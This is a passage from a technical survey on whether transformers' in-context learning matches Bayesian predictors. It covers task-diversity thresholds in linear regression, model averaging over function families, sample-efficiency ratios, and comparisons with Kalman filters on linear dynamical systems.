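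The example also shows why we can't tell what a model computes from its error rate alone. Feder and Urbanke warn that good average loss is not enough to establish Bayesian behaviour. Raventós and colleagues therefore also measured the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each reference on the same prompts.

### Where the transformers switched

The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, and only the weight vectors repeated. With pools of up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the discrete estimator, predicting well on the pool and poorly on new functions. With larger pools, its error moved toward that of ridge regression. The transformer then beat the discrete estimator on new functions but did worse on the pool, where the discrete estimator has the lowest possible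 error.

This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the switch by training on more sequences from the same pool. More training on a fixed pool should bring a model closer to the discrete estimator, and it did for pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) functions. For pools of 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression instead. A smaller transformer with four layers switched between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions.

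At the threshold, the discrete estimator still did much worse than ridge regression on new functions, so the two references disagree, and similarity between the pool and the wider distribution does not explain the result. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer's imprecise memory of the pool could explain it. They replaced each pool vector in the discrete estimator's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new functions. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed estimator.

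The threshold rose only moderately with the problem's dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ functions in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. The result also held when the weights came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression isn't optimal. Above the threshold, the transformer matched the optimal estimator for that distribution, so it wasn't defaulting to ridge regression.

Task diversity depends on how much of the task space the training set covers, as well as on pool size. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this coverage by drawing training tasks from caps of different sizes on a sphere of weight vectors, then tested on tasks from the opposite side. Transformers began to succeed on the test tasks when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of dimension.

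Raventós and colleagues describe the behaviour above their threshold as "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". In ordinary training, a model's loss falls as it approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks, which here is the discrete estimator. These transformers learned a different predictor, so their training loss was higher than the discrete estimator's.

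### Is it just underfitting?

To test whether the transformers simply hadn't finished learning the pool, Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers four times as long, for 2 million steps. Below the threshold, models first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it toward the discrete estimator. Above the threshold, they kept getting closer to ridge regression until the end of training. Raventós and colleagues took this as evidence of a real difference in how the models learn, but acknowledged that the training was finite.

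Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion using a simpler learner on the same task, kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features. It learns the simple parts of the target function first. As the training set grows, it learns the average training task, then approximates ridge regression, and finally memorizes the pool of training tasks. They argue that the general solution is roughly the memorizing solution without its more complicated terms.

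The two-weight pool shows how this can happen. After one example (x, y), the two estimates are

discrete: tanh(xy) = xy − (xy)³/3 + …

ridge: xy/(1 + x²) = xy − x³y + …

Both references begin with the term xy. The pool and the normal prior have the same mean (0) and variance (1). They differ only in higher-order statistics, such as the average fourth power of the weight, which is 1 in the pool and 3 under the normal prior. A learner that has fitted only the xy term makes the same predictions under either prior.

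Turnbull and Simon conclude that the threshold depends more on how closely the pool resembles a Gaussian than on how many tasks it contains. To test this on transformers, they removed higher-order statistics from the pool without changing its size, and the transformers took much longer to memorize it.

This supports underfitting as an explanation of why the general solution comes first, but it doesn't prove that a transformer will always memorize in the end. A kernel machine with enough data eventually fits the complicated terms, but a transformer of fixed size may lack the capacity to store a large pool of tasks.

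### A weighted blend with a preference for simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, keep both references and treat training as a choice between them. Their memorizing predictor uses the training pool as its prior, and their generalizing predictor uses the wider distribution. In regression, these are the discrete estimator and ridge regression. They model the transformer's output as a blend:

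prediction = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

The weight p depends on how long the model has trained and how large the pool is:

log[p/(1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − (complexity penalty for memorizing)

N is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on training tasks. To compute the complexity penalty, Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's code and stored data, raise each compressed size to the power β, take the difference, and multiply it by ln 2. They fit α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence build up more slowly than it would for an ideal learner, because neural networks use data less efficiently.

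A memorizing predictor has to store every task in the pool, so its complexity penalty grows with the pool, while the generalizing predictor stays the same size. Early in training, this penalty outweighs the memorizing predictor's lower loss, and the model generalizes. The difference in loss counts for more as training continues, and the model may then switch to memorizing. The switch comes later with a larger pool.

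Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account in three settings:

| Setting | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor | Mean fit to the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next ball from an urn | Weighted average over the training urns | Counts of each colour so far, plus one | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Linear regression | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression | R² of 0.97 |
| Labelling a noisy item that also appears in the prompt | Compares the item with stored training items | Copies labels from similar items in the prompt | Agreement of 0.92 |

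The scores use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. Each is an average over many combinations of model size, prompt length and task dimension. For each combination, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to 80 percent of the training lengths and pool sizes and kept the rest for validation. The scores are strong evidence that a suitably weighted combination of the two references describes what these transformers do on training tasks.

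The evidence for the simplicity preference itself is weaker. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed code size is a rough measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer. In three classification conditions, the account fitted well only after they multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five.

The blend's weight p is also fixed once training ends, whatever the prompt contains, whereas a full Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would update p using the examples in the prompt. In the two-weight example, with a true weight of 0.5 and unlimited data, a fixed blend with p = ½ converges to 0.75. A Bayesian who started with equal belief in the two priors would find that neither weight in the pool fits, reject the pool and converge to 0.5. Long prompts from new tasks could distinguish a fixed p from an updated one, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their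 account only to sequences from training tasks and left new tasks for later work.

They also dispute the claim that models above the threshold only move toward ridge regression. They measure relative distance, which is 0 for a model that matches ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, and 1 for a model that matches the memorizing predictor. In regression with pools of 256 and 512 tasks, transformers got closer to both predictors during training but approached the memorizing one faster. Relative distance therefore kept rising while the absolute distance to ridge regression fell.

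The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wurgaft and colleagues think such models would eventually move away from ridge regression, but this is an extrapolation. Their regression models trained on about 13 million sequences, with an eighth of the noise variance that Raventós and colleagues used in the same dimension. In the longest runs by Raventós and colleagues, models trained on about a billion sequences and still did not move away from ridge regression above the threshold.

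### Four references for Markov chains

Later work suggests that both sides may be right, for pools of different sizes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 256 states from a pool of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and its own random transition probabilities. They compared the transformers with four references, which differ in their prior and in the statistics they take from the sequence:

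| Prior | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses how often each state follows another |
|---|---|---|
| The training pool | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| The wider distribution of chains | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |

Only 2-Mem and 2-Gen are Bayes-optimal for a learner that sees the whole sequence, since the other two ignore the order of states when inferring the chain. The 2-Gen predictor applies the add-one rule to each state separately:

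probability that b follows a = (times b has followed a + 1) / (times a has been followed by any state + 10)

All the transformers started out close to 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains in the pool, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, they jumped to 2-Gen but often drifted to 2-Mem later. The drift took longer as the pool grew, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that it would never happen with more than about 7,000 chains. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that the model memorized, gives about 5,000.

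They attribute the two thresholds to different causes. The lower one comes from a race during training between the parts of the network that memorize and those that generalize. Slowing the learning of the generalizing part roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Temporary generalization between the thresholds fits the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, and permanent generalization above the upper one would fit that of Raventós and colleagues. The upper threshold is less certain because finite training runs cannot show that generalization is permanent.

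The memorizing and generalizing models also work differently inside. In the 2-Gen phase, the network looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and checks what came next. In the 2-Mem phase, it averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this summary with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the model's predictions followed that other chain.

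Sequence length affects how easily an experimenter can tell the references apart. With 128 chains in the pool, the loss of 2-Mem came close to its final level after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 states to become comparable. 2-Mem learns faster because it only has to identify one of 128 chains, which takes 7 bits, whereas 2-Gen has to estimate 90 free probabilities. By the growth law for continuous parameters, 2-Gen's excess loss over a predictor that knows the true chain is roughly 90/(2t) nats on the next state after t states. That is 0.065 bits after 1,000 states and 0.0065 bits after 10,000.

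A transformer that implements 2-Gen perfectly will therefore show a clear gap to 2-Mem on training chains at 256 states, and the gap will nearly vanish on much longer sequences even though the transformer's computation hasn't changed. On new chains, 2-Mem settles on the training chain that fits best and keeps a permanent gap to 2-Gen however long the sequence is, as the discrete estimator did when the true weight was 0.5.

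### Does "non-Bayesian" survive?

Above the threshold, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues did worse on pool tasks than a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the pool. Their claim that the transformers are non-Bayesian therefore holds in the narrow sense they give it, but this result doesn't show that the transformers perform no Bayesian inference at all. The transformers' predictions closely matched ridge regression, which is exact Bayesian inference under a different prior.

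Even the narrow claim needs checking, because the discrete estimator is given the exact pool, while a transformer has to learn it from training sequences. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner also estimates its topics from training documents. It is identical to the generalizing predictor when it has no documents and becomes the memorizing one when it has unlimited documents. Generalizing can therefore be the Bayes-optimal response to a shortage of training data. In their experiments with hidden topics, transformers began to memorize about where the theory predicts, when training words outnumber the pool's parameters.

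A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the regression result, though. A pool of 32,768 functions with eight weights each has 262,144 parameters, and the main transformer trained on about 2 billion input-output pairs, or nearly 8,000 per parameter. An ideal learner should be able to estimate the pool's weights closely from that much data, so the transformer's departure from the discrete estimator probably comes from the network's limits or from how it trains.

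A Bayesian predictor could also handle new tasks by keeping a little probability outside the pool. With 99 percent of its prior on the pool and 1 percent on the wider distribution, its total log loss on any sequence would be at most 0.015 bits higher than with the pool alone, and it would still converge to the right answer on new tasks. But it would do almost as well as the discrete estimator on the pool, and the transformers above the threshold did not do as well.

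Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian once they add a preference for simple predictors and an allowance for inefficient learning. Some prior can justify almost any behaviour after the fact, so their conclusion is informative mainly because the same three parameters also predict behaviour at training lengths and pool sizes outside the fit.

A stricter test doesn't require a choice of prior. If the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast must stay the same on average when the next observation is drawn from the forecast itself. The Laplace predictor passes this test on the first flip: its forecast moves from one half to either two thirds or one third with equal probability, so its average stays at one half. Feder and Urbanke report that Falck, Wang and Holmes derived such a condition in 2024 and found that language models violate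 it. The condition doesn't apply directly to the regression transformers, because they output a single number instead of a distribution. It does apply to models that predict draws from an urn, and a violation there would rule out exact Bayesian inference under any prior.

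## Regression with an unknown function family: turning a loss gap into extra examples

The regression tasks in the previous section were all linear, so a learner only had to infer the coefficients. If the function can be either a line or a curve, the learner must also infer the kind of function, or family. This allows a new oracle that knows the family but not the coefficients.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, extended the set-up of Garg and colleagues by drawing a function family for each prompt, then a function from that family, and then the examples. The transformer saw only the examples.

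### Averaging over families

The Bayes-optimal predictor for this problem uses Bayesian model averaging. It fits every family to the examples, computes how probable each family is, and averages their predictions:

prediction = Σ (probability of family i, given the examples) × (posterior mean prediction within family i)

The predictor updates each family's probability after each example, just as it reweighted the coin biases after each flip. To do this, it fits each family to the earlier examples and uses the density that the fitted family gives to the new output.

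Suppose the function is either wx or wx², with equal probability. The coefficient w has a standard normal prior, and the noise variance is 0.1. The true function is x, and the outputs happen to fall exactly on it. The first example is (1, 1). Both families give the same prediction at x = 1, so each keeps a probability of one half, and the estimate of w is 0.91 under both.

At x = 2, the linear family predicts 1.82 with a variance of 0.46, and the quadratic family predicts 3.64 with a variance of 1.55. The actual output, 2, has a density of 0.565 under the linear family and 0.135 under the quadratic family, so the linear family's probability rises to 0.81. After w is re-estimated in each family, the linear family predicts 2.94 at x = 3 and the quadratic family predicts 4.74, for a weighted average of 3.29.

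The family oracle is given that the function is linear, so it predicts 2.94, much closer to the true value of 3. It isn't exact because it still has to estimate w. A third example, (3, 3), raises the odds in favour of the linear family about 20-fold, to 83 to 1, and from then on the two predictors nearly agree.

The extra loss from having to learn the task therefore has two parts, one from not knowing the coefficients and one from not knowing the function family. A model's gap to the family oracle is the loss from not knowing the family plus the model's Bayes gap.

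Panwar and colleagues tested a transformer on two families of noise-free linear functions with ten weights. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a normal distribution. The transformer's error almost exactly matched that of Bayesian model averaging. The researchers also gave the transformer 20 test inputs after the same prompt and solved for the weights its answers implied. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian average at every prompt length, which is stronger evidence that the transformer behaves like Bayesian model averaging than matching error curves alone.

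They argue that a transformer doesn't need to recognize the task before solving it, because the averaging formula does both together. The match between the transformer's predictions and the formula's is evidence against a model that commits to one family. But a network that computed the family probabilities in one layer and used them in a later one would make the same predictions.

On some other mixtures, which included neural networks or decision trees, the transformer did about as well as transformers trained on only one family. A single-family transformer resembles a family oracle because it doesn't have to infer the family, but it may have its own Bayes gap.

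### How quickly the family becomes clear

Wakayama and Suzuki compared a transformer with Bayesian model averaging and the family oracle. Their functions have five inputs. In one family the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and in the other it is a weighted sum of their hyperbolic tangents, which flatten for large inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples each.

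On 1,000 test prompts, the Bayes gap was below 0.01. The gap to the family oracle was large at first but nearly disappeared after three or four examples.

The speed is partly due to the choice of families, which are easy to tell apart. The weights average 3 in the first family and −3 in the second, so the outputs usually rise with the inputs in one and fall in the other. If both families had the same average weights, a learner would have to detect the curve flattening to distinguish them. With fewer than five examples and so little noise, either family could usually fit the data almost exactly.

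A harder test used three families, adding one whose features are the squares of the inputs with their signs kept. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest noise level:

| Examples | Transformer | Bayesian model averaging | Family oracle | Cost of not knowing the family | Bayes gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 | 13.96 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.814 | 1.738 | 1.136 | 0.602 | 0.076 |
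| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.096 | 0.047 |

After one example, the unknown family accounts for 93 percent of the transformer's gap to the oracle. After five, the Bayes gap is much smaller but accounts for a third of the gap to the oracle. The last row is less reliable than the others. The wrong families have an average probability of only 0.1 percent by then, so a few prompts on which a wrong family is still the most probable could produce most of the 0.096.

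Higher noise slowed identification. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the wrong families' average probability after five examples was 0.54 percent.

### Why uncertainty about the family fades exponentially

Wakayama and Suzuki also proved a theorem about this speed for the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it doesn't depend on a network's architecture. For each new output, the logarithm of its density under a wrong family divided by its density under the true one is negative on average. If this average is always −D or lower, the log odds of the wrong family fall by about Dt after t examples, so the odds shrink roughly like e^(−Dt).

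An unlucky prompt can slow this down. The theorem therefore counts on only half the expected fall and adds a second term for prompts that don't achieve even that:

posterior variance ≤ (minimax risk of the true family) + 5B² [ (1 − α)/α × e^(−Dt/2) + (n − 1) × e^(−Ct) ]

The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any predictor can guarantee within the true family. There are n families, α is the prior probability of the true one, and B is the largest size of any function value. The constant C is larger when D is large and the log ratio fluctuates little. Because n only multiplies an exponential, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of n.

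Uncertainty about the coefficients fades much more slowly than uncertainty about the function family. In ordinary regression, the error it causes falls roughly as 1/t after t examples, so it accounts for most of the error from not knowing the task after the first few examples. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that benchmarks with few examples mainly test whether a model identifies the kind of task, while longer ones also test whether it learns the details of that particular task.

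The theorem requires D to stay above zero as examples accumulate. This holds if no function in a wrong family can match the true one, but it fails if a wrong family contains the true function. For example, a family of quadratics that includes a linear term can fit any straight line. Once its estimated squared coefficient is close to zero, it predicts almost as well as the linear family. By the growth law for continuous parameters, the evidence against it grows only as about ½ ln t nats for the extra coefficient, so its odds fall like 1/√t rather than exponentially. This slow identification does little harm because the larger family's predictions are nearly right.

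### The network that averages its examples

A second theorem, which does depend on architecture, bounds the Bayes gap of a trained network. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a uniform-attention transformer, which weights all examples equally, whereas an ordinary transformer weights them according to their content. The uniform-attention model turns each example into m features, averages each feature over the prompt, and passes the averages and the new input to a second network that produces the answer.

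This is less restrictive than it sounds. If the order of the examples carries no information, the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores it too, and averages of enough features can describe an unordered set of examples as precisely as needed. For sufficiently smooth Bayes-optimal predictors, the expected Bayes gap is at most about

m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, d is the number of inputs plus one, and s is a smoothness exponent of at most 1. The first term comes from having too few features and the others from having too little training data.

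With five inputs and s = 1, the best choice of m makes the main part of the bound fall as (pN)^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many training examples. This is an upper bound, so a real network may improve faster.

Wakayama and Suzuki have not extended the bound to ordinary attention, where the weights depend on the prompt. Their experiments used ordinary attention, so the results test whether the same pattern appears outside the theorem's conditions. The measured Bayes gap fell with more training prompts and with longer ones. A formula using both the number and length of prompts explained 91 percent of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one of them explained 3 percent or less. The single-quantity formulas were at a disadvantage, however, because the other quantity also varied in the data they had to fit.

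### What a small gap costs in examples

A Bayes gap below 0.01 is tiny compared with the transformer's error after one example. It is less impressive at the end of a 15-example prompt. Once the family is clear, least squares on the linear family has an expected error of about

0.01 × 5 / (15 − 5 − 1) = 0.0056,

where 0.01 is the noise variance and 5 is the number of weights. A gap of 0.01 at that point would nearly triple the error, to 0.0156. The ideal predictor does better than that with only 10 examples. The reported figure is an upper limit on an average, so the actual gap at 15 examples may be much smaller, but it shows why the size of a loss gap is hard to interpret without the ideal error beside it.

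Joo and Klabjan convert the gap into the number of examples needed to reach a target error. Suppose the ideal predictor's error after t examples is 1/t, and a model's error is always 0.005 higher:

| Target error | Examples for the ideal predictor | Examples for the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.006 | 167 | 1,000 | 6 |
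| 0.005 | 200 | Never reaches it | – |

The gap in loss, g, is the same in every row. To reach a target error q, the model has to bring the 1/t part of its error down to q − g, so it needs about q/(q − g) times as many examples as the ideal predictor.

The number of extra examples the model needs depends on how steeply the ideal error falls. If it falls as 1/√t, the ideal predictor needs 10,000 examples to reach an error of 0.01, and the model needs 40,000. If it falls as e^(−t), the same gap amounts to less than one extra example. A given Bayes gap therefore corresponds to few extra examples while the ideal predictor is still distinguishing between clearly different families, and to many more once it is refining coefficients.

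### Measuring the extra examples

Joo and Klabjan adapted their set-up from Panwar and colleagues. Each function is a sum of sine and cosine waves plus a constant. The number of frequencies, from 1 to 10, defines the family, so the largest family has 21 coefficients. Larger families contain the smaller ones, so the exponential theorem does not apply.

They tested nine scenarios, one for each combination of three noise levels and three coefficient sizes. For each, they trained a separate GPT-2 model on prompts of up to 50 examples, then tested it on prompts of up to 100. The ideal reference was Bayesian model averaging over the ten families, with ridge regression within each family.

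Their performance ratio is defined for a particular target error:

performance ratio = (examples the model needs to reach the target) / (examples the best reference needs)

A ratio of 1.2 against Bayesian model averaging means the model needs 20 percent more examples to reach the same error. A given error is harder to reach in a noisy scenario than in a clean one, so Joo and Klabjan set separate error targets for each scenario. They ranked the transformer's errors at different prompt lengths and used quantiles of that ranking as targets, with higher quantiles meaning lower error. They then averaged the ratios over the nine scenarios.

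| Target quantile | Average performance ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (easy) | About 1.1 |
| 0.7 | About 1.2 |
| 0.99 (hardest) | About 1.45 |

The transformer needed 19 examples on average to reach the 0.3 quantile, so it was close to optimal on short prompts. If the ideal error above the noise falls roughly as 1/t, a ratio of 1.1 means the Bayes gap is about 9 percent of the target error, and a ratio of 1.45 means it is about 31 percent. The transformer's error kept falling with more examples, so its error curve alone would not have revealed the growing inefficiency.

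These targets come from the transformer's own results, so it could always reach them. The ratios therefore leave out any lower errors that only Bayesian model averaging achieved within 100 examples.

Bayesian model averaging has to fit all ten families, so Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with three rules that need less computation because they choose one family and fit only that. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) picks the family with the best fit after subtracting one nat of log-likelihood per coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts ½ ln t nats per coefficient, the same amount as in the growth law. The third rule picks the family with the highest posterior probability.

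On easy targets, up to the 0.3 quantile, the transformer needed the fewest examples in every scenario. The rules did worse because a short prompt often leaves several families plausible, and choosing one discards the rest. The order reversed on hard targets, from the 0.8 quantile up, where the transformer reached the target in only about 80 percent of scenarios, even when allowed three times as many examples as the best method. These targets came from the results of both the transformer and AIC, so some were lower than any error the transformer achieved. The test also stopped at 100 examples, so a failure may only mean that the transformer needed more.

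### Is the problem the length of the prompt?

The transformers were trained on prompts with at most 50 examples, which corresponds on average to the 0.6 quantile. The rise in the ratio from 1.2 to 1.45 therefore comes mostly from prompts longer than any in training. Within the training range, the transformers needed roughly 10 to 20 percent more examples than the ideal predictor.

Joo and Klabjan argue that length alone can't explain the inefficiency, because it had already begun within the training range and the error curves showed no visible break at 50 examples, except in two scenarios with weak signals. Some inefficiency therefore exists even at familiar lengths, but a model trained on longer prompts might not have a ratio of 1.45 at the same targets.

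They also measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of Bayesian model averaging, which directly estimates the Bayes gap. This difference levelled off after a few examples, while the predictions of BIC and the highest-posterior rule kept getting closer to those of Bayesian model averaging. The difference levelled off similarly for a simple average that gave all ten families fixed, equal weights.

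### Is the inefficiency intrinsic?

Joo and Klabjan conclude that the growing inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, and the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version still calls it "inherent". They support this with a lower bound on how many extra examples a model needs. The bound assumes that, beyond some prompt length, the model's excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor never falls below a floor Δ.

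Suppose the ideal predictor just reaches the target loss after t examples. The model's loss is then still at least Δ higher, so to reach the target it needs enough further examples to reduce the ideal predictor's own loss by about Δ. Each new example usually provides less information about the next output than the one before, so stricter targets require more extra examples.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to any predictor with such a floor, including the equal-weight average, and it doesn't explain why in-context learning would create one. If a model's excess loss shrank in proportion to the ideal loss, the ratio would stay constant. For example, with an ideal error of 1/t and an excess of 0.1/t, the model would need 10 percent more examples to reach any target error.

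A fixed program that carries out Bayesian model averaging adapts to its examples without changing any weights, and it has no Bayes gap at any prompt length. Learning from a prompt with fixed weights therefore can't by itself cause a floor in the gap. Any floor must come from how closely a trained transformer approximates Bayesian model averaging.

The evidence for a floor in the tested models is fairly good. Besides the levelling off, Joo and Klabjan found that excess loss rose sharply on prompts more than twice as long as those in training. They also trained models on prompts of 100 and 200 examples, and trained models of half, double and triple the standard size. Longer training prompts and larger models both lowered the excess loss, but it did not approach zero on long prompts in either case.

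These tests covered only one of the nine scenarios and a narrow range of sizes. A curve that looks flat up to 100 examples may still be falling slowly. An excess that shrinks as 1/√t, for instance, drops by only 29 percent between 50 and 100 examples. The performance ratio would still rise in that case, because the ideal error falls faster. The finding of growing inefficiency therefore holds without a permanent floor, which is needed only for the claim that some targets stay out of reach however many examples the model receives.

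The theorem for uniform attention is also evidence against a floor shared by all in-context learners, because its bound on the Bayes gap goes to zero as the number of features and the amount of training data grow. The two results are compatible, since Wakayama and Suzuki increase the amount of training while keeping prompts at the lengths used in training, and Joo and Klabjan lengthen the prompts for a model that has finished training. Each trained model could have its own floor, which further training could lower.

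Joo and Klabjan suggest, from published scaling laws, that lowering the excess would take an exponential increase in data or computing power. A power law is less severe than that, because each halving of the excess multiplies the required data or computing power by the same factor, but that factor can still be very large. If the excess were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the amount of training data, each halving would take 1,024 times as much data.

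## Linear dynamical systems: the Kalman filter given the true matrices

Unlike in the regression tasks, a predictor that knows the true rule for a time series can still use earlier observations, because each observation depends on what came before. For example, a radar gives noisy readings of an aircraft's position. The next reading depends on the aircraft's true position and velocity, which the radar never observes exactly but which earlier readings help to estimate.

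A linear dynamical system is a standard model of such a series. It has a hidden state x, which is a list of n numbers, and an output y, which the predictor sees:

xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + process noise

yₜ = H xₜ + measurement noise

The transition matrix F moves the state forward one step, and the observation matrix H turns the state into an output. The process noise and measurement noise are Gaussian, with covariance matrices Q and R.

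Rudolf Kalman published the usual method for predicting such systems in 1960. The Kalman filter keeps an estimate m of the state and a covariance matrix P for the error in that estimate. At each time step it first predicts the new state:

m ← F m

P ← F P Fᵀ + Q

When the output y arrives, the filter updates its estimate:

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

m ← m + K (y − H m)

P ← (I − K H) P

K is the Kalman gain, which sets how far the estimate moves toward the new output. Suppose the state is a single number and F, H, Q and R all equal 1, so the state takes a random walk. The filter starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. The prediction step leaves the estimate at 0 and raises the variance to 2. If the output is 3, the gain is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, so the estimate moves to 2 and the variance falls to 2/3. The filter then predicts a next output of 2.

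As a benchmark, the filter receives the true F, H, Q and R. It still has to infer the hidden state, just as the KT Oracle had to infer each coin's bias. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, no predictor that sees the same outputs has a lower expected squared error. *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) calls the filter "the optimal model-dependent learner". It is model-dependent because it uses the true matrices, whereas a transformer that sees only the outputs has to infer the system as well as the state.

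### What one unknown coefficient costs

The extra prediction error from lacking the system's true parameters is easiest to calculate when the predictor receives the exact state. Suppose the state is a single number, and the next state is *a* times the current one plus noise with variance 0.1. The coefficient *a* has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the current state is 1, the oracle predicts a, and its expected squared error is 0.1, all of it from the noise. The best possible learner with no observations predicts 0 and has an expected error of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is 11 times the oracle's. One observed step from state 1 reduces the variance of a to 1/(1 + 1/0.1) = 1/11, so the learner's expected error on another step from state 1 is about 0.19. After ten such steps, it is 0.11.

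Not knowing a adds an expected squared error equal to the square of the current state times the remaining variance of a. A large state therefore increases this error, but the next step also provides more information about a.

When the state is hidden, the Bayes-optimal predictor runs a Kalman filter for every possible system and averages the predictions, weighting each by its system's probability given the outputs. This average usually has no simple formula, but the filter for the true system is easy to run.

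### Matching a filter that knows the system

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer that sees only a system's outputs with a Kalman filter that is given the system's exact matrices. The systems had ten state variables and five outputs, and the process and measurement noise each had a variance of 0.01. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on 50-step sequences from 20,000 systems, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The transformer's error was higher than the filter's at first but matched it after about 20 steps.

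The paper describes the transformer's performance as equal to the filter's "or better". On average, no predictor can beat the filter when the filter's assumptions hold, so a real advantage means that one of those assumptions has failed. The transformer did better when the noise was correlated over time. Each noise term was the sum of five random draws, four of which also went into the next term. The filter had the right variances but treated successive terms as independent. A filter that included the recent draws in its hidden state would have been optimal.

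The transformer also beat an extended Kalman filter on a simulated quadrotor drone. This filter approximates a nonlinear system as linear around its current estimate, so it isn't optimal even with the true parameters.

The match on ordinary linear systems is harder to explain. F and H have 150 entries between them, while 20 steps supply only 100 output values. Outputs alone can't determine these matrices anyway, because changing the hidden state's coordinates changes both matrices but leaves every output the same.

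Vladarean and colleagues suggest that the transformer may not need the matrices and could instead use autoregression, which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of recent ones. In the random walk above, the Kalman gain settles at 0.618. Each prediction is then 0.618 times the latest output plus 0.382 times the previous prediction, so the weights on past outputs are 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and so on. The last five outputs account for 99 percent of the total weight, so a predictor that learned those five weights would nearly match the filter without estimating Q or R.

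Fitting an autoregression to past outputs is a form of what learning theorists call improper learning, because the predictor need not correspond to any system in the class. Vladarean and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Kozdoba and colleagues showing that it can work well. For any finite family of systems and any tolerance, the best autoregression on a long enough window of past outputs comes within that tolerance of the best Kalman filter in the family.

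A learner still has to estimate the weights. With five outputs, an autoregression on just the last two steps has 50 coefficients, and a plain least-squares fit to 20 steps would be noisy, so the transformer probably also relies on what it learned in training about which systems are likely.

Two other tests by Balim and colleagues are consistent with this. The transformer did worse when they trained it at one noise level and tested it at another, especially a higher one. The filter received the new noise level, so part of the transformer's gap to the filter comes from the change in the task distribution. The transformer also matched the filter less closely on systems with upper-triangular transition matrices, in which the effects of old noise last longer. Balim and colleagues suggest that longer prompts could help.

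### Putting the matrices in the prompt

A transformer that predicts worse than the Kalman filter may have failed to infer the system or failed to track its state. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, separated these possibilities by putting the system's parameters in the prompt and then withholding them in stages. They trained a 32-layer transformer on prompts of up to 40 steps. Their main systems had eight state variables and one output per step, and they drew a new observation matrix, a single row of numbers, at every step.

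They report the errors for linear systems as curves. The filter had all the parameters in every condition:

| Withheld from the transformer | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to the filter's, especially on longer prompts |
| Noise covariances | Almost unchanged |
| Noise covariances and F, eight state variables | Much worse, closest to stochastic gradient descent |
| Noise covariances and F, two state variables | Approaches the filter's as the prompt grows |
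| All parameters, including the observation rows | Rises sharply |

When the prompt contains all the parameters, the transformer has the same information as the Kalman filter, so any gap between them is a failure to filter, which includes failing to use the matrices. The close match shows that the transformer can track a hidden state when it is given the system's parameters. If its error rises when F is left out of the prompt, the increase comes from having to infer F.

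That increase still includes both the unavoidable error from having to infer F and any extra error from inferring it less well than possible. When the state has eight variables, F has 64 entries, but the two methods that Akram and Vikalo used to generate it leave 29 or 36 free numbers. The transformer has to infer these and the changing state from at most 40 noisy outputs. With two state variables, F has only two or three free numbers. Even an ideal learner would do much worse with eight variables than with two, so the transformer's poor result there doesn't show how much of its error was avoidable.

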